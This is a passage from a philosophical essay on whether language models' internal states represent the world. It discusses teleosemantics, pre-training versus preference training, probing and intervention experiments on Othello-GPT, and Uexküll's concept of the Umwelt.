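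Othello is an unusually favourable case, though. The moves so far determine the position, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a fact about the text. The rules also constrain the records so tightly that the text always matches the board. But ordinary text contains lies, mistakes and fiction. The best predictor of what a sentence will say about Poland is what its author believed and wanted to say, so a compact model of the text would have to track authors at least as closely as it tracks Poland. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to ground states only in limited domains, and they present their argument about pre-training more tentatively than the one about post-training.

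*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) uses small language models as "laboratory organisms" to study whether optimisation selects for tracking the world or only for distinctions that help prediction. The two can differ whenever two states of the world would lead people to write the same text, because telling those states apart then doesn't change a model's loss.

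### What does post-training select for?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Its scores then serve as the rewards for adjusting the language model. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, does without the reward model. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it minimises

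−log σ(β(m_w − m_l)).

m_w is the logarithm of how many times more probable w has become since this stage of training began, and m_l is the same quantity for l. σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the constant β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Apart from the answers themselves, the only outside information in the formula is which one the judge preferred.

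Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a simple case in which judges rank answers solely by how truthful they are. Training then strengthens the internal states that help the model give true answers by carrying information about the relevant facts. These states thereby acquire the function of carrying that information, and whether they succeed depends on how the world is. They can have this function even if the model sometimes gets facts wrong, just as a frog's signal can be for food even if the frog usually snaps at specks. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training for helpfulness and harmlessness also brings in standards that depend on the world, but accuracy is their clearest case, and they limit the claim to domains where training has emphasised it.

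Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should decide whether a model has content, since models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière rightly reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since many simple animals have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without any. They also note that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

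However, preference training is designed not to change a model too much, so many of the model's states may date from pre-training. An old state can acquire a new function, as penguins' flippers did after their ancestors stopped flying. But this happens only if post-training kept the state partly because it contributed to true answers, so many states may keep their old functions.

### Suppose Poland moves its capital

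Williams gives an example in which predicting text differs from getting the facts right. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A language model that hasn't been retrained does the same. Its answer is now wrong if its task is to name capitals, but as good as before if its task is to predict the next token.

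Williams follows Shea in identifying a model's task from the outcomes that training stabilised. Pre-training stabilises probable continuations. These are often true, but a false continuation doesn't count as a failure in pre-training if it is the most probable one. Williams argues that human feedback, by contrast, selects against false answers because they are false.

Some invented numbers show how far these standards can diverge. Engineers now train a model on fresh text, in which 95% of the relevant sentences still say "Warsaw" and 5% say "Kraków". Model A gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95 and "Kraków" 0.05. Its expected loss is −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05, or about 0.20 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Model B reverses the two probabilities, and its expected loss is −0.95 ln 0.05 − 0.05 ln 0.95, or about 2.85 nats. Pre-training therefore favours A, even though A usually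 gives the false answer, while a reward of one point for each true answer favours B.

A human rater can award a point only to the answer they believe. If 95% of raters haven't heard the news, A earns 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 points per answer, and B earns 0.095.

| Training signal | Model A (mostly "Warsaw") | Model B (mostly "Kraków") | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss (lower is better) | 0.20 | 2.85 | A |
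| Approval from raters, 95% of whom believe it is Warsaw | 0.905 | 0.095 | A |
| One point for the true answer | 0.05 | 0.95 | B |

These raters may be trying to reward true answers, but they give higher ratings to the model that is usually wrong. Williams's claim about human feedback therefore holds only where raters know the facts or look them up.

The numbers are also compatible with a pre-trained model tracking the real capital. If "Kraków" appears in government documents and "Warsaw" in holiday blogs, a model that can distinguish the two kinds of text can get its loss below 0.20 nats, and a state that tracks the real capital might help it do so. Williams allows that a pre-trained model could start from the true capital and then adjust its answer because the writer of the text seems bad at geography. He proposes an experiment that would distinguish such a model from one that relies on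 word statistics alone.

### Tokens, beliefs or the world

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the requirements of teleosemantics and reaches a different conclusion from Coelho Mollo and Millière's. It argues that current language models have serious difficulty meeting the requirement of a selection history. It concludes that activation vectors and features in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together and how often), and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of a model's outputs.

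There are three main candidates for what the state behind the answer "Warsaw" represents. If it represents token statistics, it is wrong only when the word is more or less likely than the state indicates. If it represents human beliefs, it is wrong when most people think the capital is somewhere else. If it represents the world, it becomes wrong on the day Poland moves its capital.

The dispute is about what each kind of training responds to. If two possible worlds contained exactly the same text but Poland had a different capital in each, pre-training would make the same changes to the weights in both, so the difference in capitals can't explain why training kept one state over another. Training on raters' judgments would likewise make the same changes in two worlds where the raters have the same beliefs and only the facts differ. In that case P(reward | belief, fact) = P(reward | belief),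 which means that once we know what the rater believes, the fact doesn't help predict the reward. The frog's case seems different, because a speck doesn't feed a frog however much it looks like a fly, whereas a model that repeats a rater's mistake gets the full reward.

Those who think the states represent the world can reply that every causal chain has a last link that makes the earlier ones redundant in this sense. A frog survives because nutrients reach its cells. Once we know that they do, it doesn't matter whether they came from a fly, but nobody concludes that the frog's signal is about nutrients in its cells. Raters approved of "Warsaw" because they believed it was the capital, and they believed that because it was. Pupils also earn marks by agreeing with their teachers, but that doesn't make their thoughts about uranium thoughts about their teachers' beliefs.

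This reply works where beliefs follow the facts, as they usually do for capital cities. It fails where raters share a lasting misconception, because training then selects for states that match the misconception rather than the facts. What a model's states represent may therefore vary by subject. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider the possibility that the contents match no human concept. For instance, a state might track which answers a careful reader would accept, which depends on facts, beliefs and style.

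Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but objects that selection for linguistic adequacy borrows its link to the world from human raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply, as they do about uranium, that a borrowed link is still a link. This is a good answer about where a model's information comes from, but Cojocariu's objection also applies to the standard of success. Someone with false beliefs about uranium may be harmed by it even if all their teachers shared those beliefs. During preference training, by contrast, an answer counts as a failure only if a rater, or a reward model that imitates raters, marks it down.

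*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) goes further, arguing that language models can access truths about the world only through the people who supply the text and ratings, who can alter both as they like. It concludes that language models are anti-representationalist, since no principle guarantees that a model keeps representing the world. But representation doesn't need such a guarantee. If an experimenter filled a frog's pond with specks, that wouldn't show that the frog's signal had never represented anything.

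The token-statistics answer fits pre-trained models best, but it has the odd consequence that what people call hallucination may not involve any misrepresentation. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an online forum, discusses a language model that says Santa exists. People who call this a hallucination are judging the model against their own understanding. Judged by how well it predicts the next tokens, the model may be making no mistake.

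Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers construct. Ruyant means that the whole model represents this class in the way a scientific model represents its target. This is closer to observer-relative content than to what an internal state represents for the system.

### Rewards that a program checks

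In some post-training, a program replaces the rater, so no one's opinion of the particular answer affects the reward. The program may check whether code the model wrote passes a set of tests, or compare the model's answer to a math problem with a stored solution.

Rewarding a model for code that passes tests comes closest to what Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument needs. Suppose a model writes a sorting function that looks correct to every programmer who reads it but crashes on an empty list. Human raters would reward it, but it would fail a test that includes an empty list. With tests, the reward depends on what happens when a computer runs the code, which can differ from what anyone expects. States that help a model write working code can therefore acquire the function of carrying information about how programs behave. But people still choose the tests. If no test includes an empty list,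 training may reward code that crashes on one, and if a test contains a mistake, training will reward code that conforms to the mistake.

Checking against stored answers is less helpful, because a stored answer records what someone once believed. If Poland changed its capital, a program that looks up the capital in a database would go on rewarding "Warsaw" until someone updated the entry. A human rater who consulted the latest official announcement would do better. A check helps when a different fact would have led to a different reward, and automatic checks achieve this much more easily in programming than in geography.

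Mathematical truths don't change, so a correct stored solution never goes out of date. But the information condition is hard to apply to mathematical contents, because it isn't clear that a state can be causally related to a number.

### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

In natural selection, members of a population vary, and those that do better leave more copies. Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains language models, instead adjusts a single set of weights. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) defend language models against the charge that they can't represent the world because they only learn to predict words. They compare training to artificial selection, in which a breeder chooses animals for some trait, but note that changes to the weights aren't random. A mutation happens whether or not it is useful, whereas gradient descent computes which changes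 should lower the loss.

In its basic form, the algorithm changes each weight w by −η ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. The derivative measures how fast the loss would change if w changed slightly. A critic could say that this isn't selection, because the algorithm doesn't try several variants and keep the best.

But functions don't seem to require random variation. Pumping would still explain why animals have hearts even if helpful mutations had been more common than chance would predict. For a weight that connects two units, the derivative is the activity of the sending unit multiplied by a measure of how the receiving unit's input affected the loss. What a state did when the network processed earlier text therefore helps explain why the connections that use it grew stronger. Many engineers also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so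 connections tend to fade unless they keep lowering the loss. This process appears to be enough to give states selected functions, since their earlier effects explain why training kept them.

Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection. The model produces varied answers by random sampling, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable.

If a network's history determines what its states represent, two identical networks can represent different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and give their own version of Swampman, in which a random number generator happens to give an untrained network exactly the weights of a fully trained one. This "Swamp LLM" would answer every question as the trained model does, but its states would represent nothing until further training gave them functions. In a variant, a network reaches by pre-training alone the same weights as a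 model that also had preference tuning, and it lacks the contents that the other model got from that tuning. No experiment on the networks themselves could detect the difference, because they perform the same computations. Ordinary copies of a model have the same contents as the original, since their weights come from its training.

This result is uncomfortable for researchers who want to find out what a model represents by examining it. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for an alternative to functions that derive from a system's causal history.

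### Can a state acquire a function within one prompt?

A model's weights usually stay fixed while it answers a prompt, but it can still learn a new task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Patel and Pavlick, for instance, tested whether language models could learn to match colour words with numerical colour codes from examples in a prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that success in this task depends on the world, because "cyan" has a right code and many wrong ones. They suggest that, while processing the prompt, a model may carry out a kind of optimisation that selects activation patterns suited to the task. Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks trained to predict sequences can develop a learning procedure of this kind.

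This probably doesn't count as selection in the relevant sense. Selection keeps a state because of what it has already achieved, and within a single prompt the model usually gets no score for its answers. If the model's internal steps optimise anything, they optimise agreement with the examples. If a prompt gave every colour the wrong code, the same steps would fit the wrong codes.

Millikan's derived functions are more promising. Training may have selected mechanisms whose function is to form new states in response to new text, much as the octopus's skin forms new patterns on an unfamiliar seabed. If a prompt describes a village whose bridge floods every spring, the states the model forms could have the function of carrying information about that village, even if the training text never mentioned it.

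But a state's derived function depends on the function of the mechanism that produces it. If training kept the mechanism because it helped predict tokens, the new states' function is to help predict the rest of the text. If post-training kept it because it helped the model answer questions accurately, the states may be about the village. In-context learning can therefore let a model represent new subjects, but it doesn't settle whether the new states are about text, beliefs or the world.

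### Do the outputs mean anything?

A model's sentences might be meaningful even if its internal states represent nothing outside the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain the meaning of the outputs by the content of the internal states that help cause them. Grindrod instead proposes to apply theories of linguistic meaning directly to the outputs. On this approach, a model can lack mental content and still produce meaningful sentences, because its words belong to an existing language.

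On Millikan's theory, people have kept copying the word "Warsaw" because it lets them talk about Warsaw, so referring to the city is part of the word's function, much as pumping is the heart's. On this view, a model that writes "Warsaw" produces another copy because of those earlier uses. If ants happened to trace the same letters in the sand, they wouldn't be copying anything, and their marks would have meaning only for someone who read them.

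*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* denies that this is enough. It argues that outputs have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have the right ones. It also rejects the idea that deferring to other speakers could replace those intentions. The paper accepts that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from what a model writes, much as a forester does from tree rings.

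It is debatable whether meaning requires intentions. A station display may assemble the sentence "The 9:40 to Kraków is late" from stored data, though the display has no intentions and nobody planned that sentence. Passengers still understand it, and it is false if the train is on time. A defender of the requirement could say that the display's sentence gets its meaning from the people who installed the display to announce delays. But a language model's engineers also intend it to produce English sentences, and if such a general intention is enough for the display, it is hard to see why it isn't enough for the model. None of this would show that the activations behind a model's sentence about Kraków are themselves about Kraków, any more than the station's sentence shows that the display represents the city to itself.

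## How can experiments separate what a model uses from what an observer can read?

Under most of the theories discussed so far, a state represents something for a system only if the system uses it. Researchers usually test for use in a language model by starting with a probe, which shows what an observer can read, and then intervening on the model to see whether its output depends on the same information.

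### What a successful probe shows

Suppose a probe predicts from one layer's activations whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, giving a probability to each label. Training adjusts the probe to lower its loss, which for each sentence is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave the correct label. Researchers then measure the average loss on sentences left out of training.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains why a low loss is evidence of information. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

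I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label Z before seeing the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so the activations carry at least H(Z) minus that loss in information about the label. If half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about grammatical number.

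Reading a property of a sentence from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model uses that property, because the sentence itself carries the same information. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives the example of Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves from written records of games. A powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the network's activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and work out the board from them. It would then report the board correctly even if the network had never computed it.

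### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, the probe has to memorise the tag for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

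| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the probe improved accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on nonsense tags, so the extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer appears to encode more grammar. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second layer were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may just mean that probes can more easily identify the current word from that layer.

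*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can have learned the random labels. Its method gets labels by prompting the model, and it still scored 74.48% on random ones. Activations that make a word easy to identify also make any fixed label for that word easier to learn, so accuracy on a control task partly reflects the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorised labels take many bits to communicate, so this measure penalises memorising without a separate control task.

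Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin was 0.284, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

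A selective probe shows that the activations carry a property in a form that is easy to read, but not that any later layer uses it.

### Harding's three conditions

According to Harding, activations represent a property in a given task if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent it. Researchers can test each condition with an experiment. To test whether the activations carry information about the property, they train a probe to predict the property from the activations and check that it succeeds on new inputs.

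Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and checking whether the output gets worse in the way they would expect. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If the model uses the information that the subject is singular, erasing it should bring the two verbs to about 50% each. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output has changed but still favours singular verbs, so the experiment hasn't shown that the model was using the erased information.

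Later layers may read a property differently from a probe, so erasing what the probe reads may leave the information the model uses intact. Harding therefore requires an intervention to make every plausible and successful probe for the property less certain. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly says that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information. An intervention can also erase too much. Erasing whether the subject is singular or plural, for example, might scramble the activations' record of the sentence's structure, and the output would then get worse because of that damage. To guard against this, researchers can train probes for other properties and check that their readings stay about the same. They can't do this for every property, so Harding also suggests comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size.

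To test for misrepresentation, researchers start with a model's mistakes. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because it took "waltzes" for a verb. Researchers can test this by changing the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word.

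*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own and so don't belong in a test for representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the condition redundant for its purposes, but it requires beliefs to meet standards of coherence and uniformity that don't apply to grammatical properties. The experiment on mistakes is still worth keeping even if the condition is not part of a definition, because, unlike a correlation, it can trace a particular failure to a state that was wrong about a particular thing.

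*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding makes the findings less general by tying representation to a particular task. The fact that the investigator chooses the task matters more for the question of whom a state is for. Harding does this deliberately, to avoid having to say which task is really the model's own. The recipe can therefore show what a model uses on a task we have chosen, but we need a theory of function to say whether the state is for that task.

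### Finding the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the other four start occupied). After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate rose only to 0.02%, which shows that the network hadn't simply memorised games.

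They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, but at least 25% of the time on an untrained network. This comparison partly answers the worry about a clever probe, because an untrained network also preserves some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe couldn't recover the board from it.

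To test whether the network uses what the probe reads, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe classified its state differently. Adjusting one layer was not enough, because later layers also draw on earlier information and partly restored the original board. They repeated the adjustment at each layer from the fourth onwards. They then took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when they scored its original predictions against the altered board.

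In another thousand cases, no legal game could have produced the altered board, so the network can't have treated the edited activations as the record of a different game. The error was even lower, at 0.06 against 2.59, which is strong evidence that the network uses a state that tracks the board.

### Why "mine" and "yours" suit the network better than black and white

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network, but instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. They found that a linear probe was now enough.

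| Method | Best accuracy at any layer (%) |
|---|---|
| Guess the most common state for that square at that turn | 61.8 |
| Linear probe: black, white or empty | 75.0 |
| Probe with a hidden layer: black, white or empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe: mine, yours or empty | 99.6 |

The rules of the game explain why. Let c be a disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white, and let t be the player to move, again +1 for black and −1 for white. Then m = t × c is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A legal move traps a line of discs with m = −1 between the new disc and one with m = +1, whoever's turn it is. In terms of colours, the rule needs one version for black and another for white. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, notes that the network predicts moves for both players, so "mine" and "yours" are more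 natural from its perspective. ("Mine" here just means belonging to the player whose turn it is, and implies nothing about whether the network has a self.)

The same formula explains why linear probes for colour did badly. Since c = t × m, a disc marked "mine" is black on one turn and white on the next, and no weighted sum of t and m gives their product. A linear probe can identify the empty squares but does little better than chance on the colours of the rest. Li and colleagues found that about 53% of squares are empty on average, so such a probe would be right about 0.53 + 0.47/2 = 76.5% of the time, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

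A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication, so the accurate probes for black and white were probably computing part of the answer themselves, by converting the network's "mine" into a colour. Their output was correct, but it was in the terms a person watching the game would naturally use. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a model in this way.

Their interventions were also simpler. To flip a disc, they added the "mine" or "yours" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. The average error was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc, with an error of 0.02 compared with 2.73. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear changes affect the predicted moves, and that the network seems to develop and use its representation of the board from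 about halfway through its layers.

The network doesn't rely only on its representation of the board, however. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Fewer squares are empty by then and more of them are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. But changing the board representation late in a game still changed the predictions, with an error of 0.112, compared with 1.988 without the change, so the network apparently has more than one way of finding legal moves.

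Othello-GPT clearly meets Harding's first two conditions. The low error rates also suggest that the edits left the rest of the board intact, since changes to other squares would have altered the network's predictions. The interventions show that the network can misrepresent the board, because a false board leads it to predict moves that are illegal in the actual game. Li and colleagues also trained a second network on games from human championships, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. A more direct test would correct the board in this network's activations. If that also corrected the illegal moves, the network's own misrepresentations would explain its mistakes.

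### A structure in the world or a structure in the words?

A structural correspondence is a mapping between two sets that preserves the relations within each set. For example, a layer might have a vector for each city, arranged so that nearby cities have nearby vectors. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves the world's structure (a homomorphism).

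Williams argues that a correspondence isn't enough, because correspondences are easy to find. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades. Williams therefore asks whether later processing is sensitive to the relations between internal states, and whether the system succeeds at its task because those relations match something. A frog's brain might be sensitive to distances between patterns of activity that happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the match wouldn't help the frog catch anything.

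When a text-trained model's activations match a real-world structure, the main rival explanation is that they match the statistics of the text, which can closely resemble that structure. Williams discusses a study by Abdou and colleagues, who found a modest match between the arrangement of colour words in language models' activations and a standard map of how colours look to people. But people also tend to use words for similar colours in similar contexts, so the activations might match the colours only because they match the statistics of colour words.

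Williams proposes to adjust separately how closely a model's activations match the world and how closely they match word statistics. This requires cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could rearrange a layer's activations to fit either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the common word pairs more closely. If the fit to the capitals makes more difference to performance, the model exploits a correspondence with the world. For a model with only pre-training, performance means assigning high probabilities to the actual next tokens, while for a model trained through human feedback to answer truthfully, it means giving true answers.

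This is the right kind of experiment, though "word statistics" can mean several things. Australia goes with Sydney if we count how often two names occur near each other, but almost certainly goes, correctly, with Canberra if we count which word follows "the capital of Australia is". A result in favour of the capitals would therefore show that the model doesn't rely on simple co-occurrence, but it could still rely on these richer patterns. The test would be more informative on subjects where most people write something false, because even the richer patterns differ from the facts there.

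### Maps and capital cities

Williams reviews three studies that provide parts of this evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 and Pythia models. An event's value along a certain direction in the activations fell between those of earlier and later events. This shows that an observer can read a map and a timeline from the models, but not whether the models use them.

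Chen and colleagues trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of the language models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then shifted the activations for a city either towards the values the probe associated with its true location or away from them. Shifting them away made the models much worse at completing sentences that say which country a city is in. Shifting them towards the true location improved the answers only slightly, perhaps because the models were already close to their best.

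Williams points out that both models had only pre-training, so by his standard Chen and colleagues should have measured the probability the models assigned to the actual text rather than how often the models named the right country. Chen and colleagues also altered only the match with real geography. Without a similar experiment on word statistics, we can't say whether the models depend on the match with geography or the match with word statistics. Harmful shifts had much larger effects than helpful ones, which is another reason for caution because a large enough change in almost any direction can damage a network's output. Harding's comparison with random changes of the same size would show how much of the damage was specific to geography.

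Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how language models answer questions about capitals. When a model answers "Warsaw" for Poland, certain layers add a vector to the activations, and without that vector the model would output "Poland". They saved the vector and added it during other prompts, which changed the output from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The same vector worked for many countries, which suggests that these layers perform an operation something like "replace the country with its capital".

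The operation was unreliable, though. In many cases the right city moved up the model's ranking but the output didn't change, and in 37% of cases the operation had no effect at all. It failed less often on some other tasks, such as turning verbs into the past tense. Williams takes the study as a hint that models are sensitive to relations between vectors, which is his first requirement. The study doesn't address his second requirement, because a step from "China" to "Beijing" could follow either the relation between a country and its seat of government or the relation between two words that often appear together. The past-tense result shows that models can make similar steps between words when no fact outside language is involved.

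### What triggers a feature and what it causes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) contrast two ways of describing a feature. Researchers can describe it by its inputs, collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. They can also describe it by its effects on the model's output, for example by strengthening the feature and seeing which tokens become more probable. A description based only on inputs can be accurate and still leave out what the feature causes the model to do.

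The "empty" direction in Othello-GPT shows how the two kinds of description can differ. Nanda and colleagues compared it with the signal that the network's first layer produces when a move has been played on a square, and found the two nearly opposite, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 (−1 is exactly opposite). Going by its inputs, then, the direction marks a move that hasn't yet appeared in the list. This is a fact about both the text and the board, since a square stays occupied once a player has used it.

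The intervention that removed a disc distinguishes between these descriptions. If the player had never made the move, the discs it captured would have kept their old colours. But the network's predictions fitted a board with one disc missing and everything else unchanged. So the direction has the effects of an empty square, even though the network computes it from the absence of a word in its input.

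The same contrast appears between Li and colleagues' two networks. The researchers measured how much changing each square's state lowered the probability of a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we'd expect if it had learned something about good play. A probe could give a square the same label in both networks even though the square's state contributes to different decisions in each.

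Describing a feature by the inputs that activate it fits theories such as Neander's, in which content depends on what the producer of a representation responds to, while describing it by its effects on outputs fits Millikan's emphasis on the consumer. But a text-trained model outputs token probabilities, so these effects can leave the feature's content unclear. If strengthening a feature makes "Warsaw" more probable, the feature might be about the city or only about the word. In Millikan's theory, content also depends on what had to be true for the effect to be useful in the past, which can't be determined from a list of effects.

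### Mappings that can match anything

To test whether a network carries out a whole algorithm, rather than just using one property, researchers map the network's states to the algorithm's variables, change a state, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. This gives much stronger evidence than a probe, but Sutter and colleagues (2025) found that an unrestricted mapping can match almost any algorithm to a network.

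Suppose, for example, that a network has memorised the sums of all pairs of single digits. Someone claims that it adds as children do at school, by working out the last digit and then whether to carry a 1. For 3 + 4, the last digit is 7 and there is nothing to carry. If the claim is right, changing the carry from 0 to 1 should change the answer from 7 to 17. An unrestricted mapping can produce this result by replacing the activations for 3 + 4 with those for 8 + 9. The network then outputs 17 and the claim passes the test, although no part of the network computed a carry. The mapping did the arithmetic, much as a powerful probe can itself work out the state of an Othello board.

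This creates what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear mappings, they may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, but if they allow every mapping, they learn very little from finding one that works.

Harding's restrictions on probes offer a way to choose between these extremes, because they depend on what the later layers could plausibly do. A probe is supposed to stand in for the part of the network that reads the state, so it shouldn't be more powerful than that part. Harding suggests choosing the smallest probe that works and keeping it linear, since there is evidence that even highly non-linear networks often read information linearly. Both restrictions could be revised if we learn more about a particular model. It also makes sense to require that a mapping to a whole algorithm work on inputs that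 weren't used to fit it, and that an equally powerful mapping fail on an untrained network.

Linearity is the hardest of these restrictions to justify in general, because whether a code is linear depends on which property we ask about. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that computes gravity, in which one neuron's activity is the square of the distance between two objects. This is a non-linear code for distance but a linear code for distance squared, which is the quantity in Newton's law. A linear probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong property. Linear probes for black and white did poorly on Othello-GPT even though the network had a simple code for the board, because that code was for the property that determines which moves are legal.

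## What is an Umwelt, and what would a text predictor's contain?

Researchers had trouble reading Othello-GPT's board until they stopped looking for the distinctions a person would naturally draw. People who study animals face a similar difficulty, since an animal may respond to features of a scene that a person would hardly notice. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) argued that every animal has its own Umwelt, which contains only what that animal can detect and act on and differs from the surroundings an observer sees.

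### The tick and the functional circle

Uexküll's best-known example is the female tick. After mating, she climbs to the tip of a twig. She has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her upwards. Then she waits, for up to eighteen years. When a mammal passes below, she detects butyric acid from its skin glands and drops. If she lands on something warm, she has probably found the mammal, so she looks for a hairless spot, burrows in and drinks her fill of blood.

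Someone watching might see a brown deer walking through a wood on a spring morning, but almost none of that makes a difference to the tick. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, Uexküll (1934) compares her to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake, because she distinguishes only butyric acid among the things around her. She doesn't need anything like the concept of a mammal. The smell, the warmth and the bare skin normally occur together only on mammals, so a tick that responds to each in turn will usually find blood.

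Uexküll calls the smell a perceptual cue, and he calls the change an animal's action makes to a thing an effect cue. An animal's perception world (Merkwelt) is what it perceives, and its effect world (Wirkwelt) is what it brings about. Together they form "one closed unit", the Umwelt.

The functional circle is the loop that joins perception and action. A perceptual cue sets off an action, the action changes the thing or the animal's relation to it, and this change ends the cue. Shores (2017) explains the last step with Uexküll's example of a cow that eats a flower. The flower's taste leads the cow to eat it, and chewing destroys the properties that set off the eating. The flower has also turned from something in a field into food, so the cues that marked it as food are no longer needed. When the cow is full, she stops responding to such cues. In the tick, several circles follow one another.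 Once she has dropped, the smell no longer matters, and warmth guides her next action.

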